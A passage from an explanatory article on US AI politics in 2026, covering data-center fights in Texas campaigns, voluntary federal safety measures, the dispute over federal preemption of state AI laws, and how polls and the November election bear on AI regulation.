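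In Texas, data centers featured in the campaigns of several winning Democrats. Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that was projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called on her opponent to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. A local organizer told Ruddock that rural voters connected the tax breaks with school closures. A voter who chose "significant regulation" in Verasight's poll may well have had government interventions like these in mind, although taxing data centers would not make AI models safer.

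### What governments did after the poll

The federal government mostly relied on voluntary measures between April and December. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework, and in September President Trump announced the agreement under which AI companies would police their own safety. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June was compulsory, but it applied to one company and was issued on national security grounds. Someone who wanted "significant" regulation in March would probably not have been satisfied with the voluntary measures.

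In Congress, the most ambitious proposal was Sanders's bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, which had little chance while Republicans were in control. The longer-running dispute is over whether federal law should override state laws. According to The Next Web (2026), the industry's central demand is a single national framework. NOTUS calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

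According to NOTUS, a push to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed it. That outcome matches public opinion, as only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll would bar states from regulating AI. Both failures came months before Verasight's interviews, so the April poll cannot have caused them. Legislators may have known from earlier polls that voters agreed with them, or they may have wanted to protect their own states' powers.

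The dispute matters because state and local governments have gone further. New York has the RAISE Act, the AI safety legislation that Bores co-wrote, and Florida became another center of the fight. The 40 local votes against data centers are the most concrete new restrictions after the poll, although they apply to land and buildings. A federal law overriding state rules on AI models might leave those local restrictions in place, depending on its wording.

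Polls appear more often in the arguments of advocates and consultants than in lawmakers' explanations of what they did. Public Citizen and the AI Policy Institute cite them to pressure Congress, and Blue Rose uses them to advise Democrats on messaging. Blue Rose recommended talking less about regulation, saying that conversations about regulation and policy details miss the point for voters, who want to know "who is looking out for me". If candidates followed that advice, it would help explain why the campaign featured electricity bills and jobs so much more than safety tests.

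The best evidence that public opinion changed behavior comes from the campaigns. Democrats in Texas chose to make data centers a campaign issue, and the AI super PACs largely stayed out of close races. The link between opinion and policy is much weaker on safety rules. Large majorities wanted testing and outside review throughout 2026, but by early December no federal law required either.

But opinion may affect policy slowly, and the members elected in November do not take office until January 2027. In June, Fortune reported that a Democratic Congress was expected to pass AI regulation with bipartisan support whatever the super PACs did. After the vote, Senator Ed Markey said that tech executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", which suggests there will at least be investigations. The industry's threat to spend money against its opponents is also less frightening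 now that Brown has won despite $64 million in opposition spending. But Trump can still veto a bill that a Democratic Congress passes.
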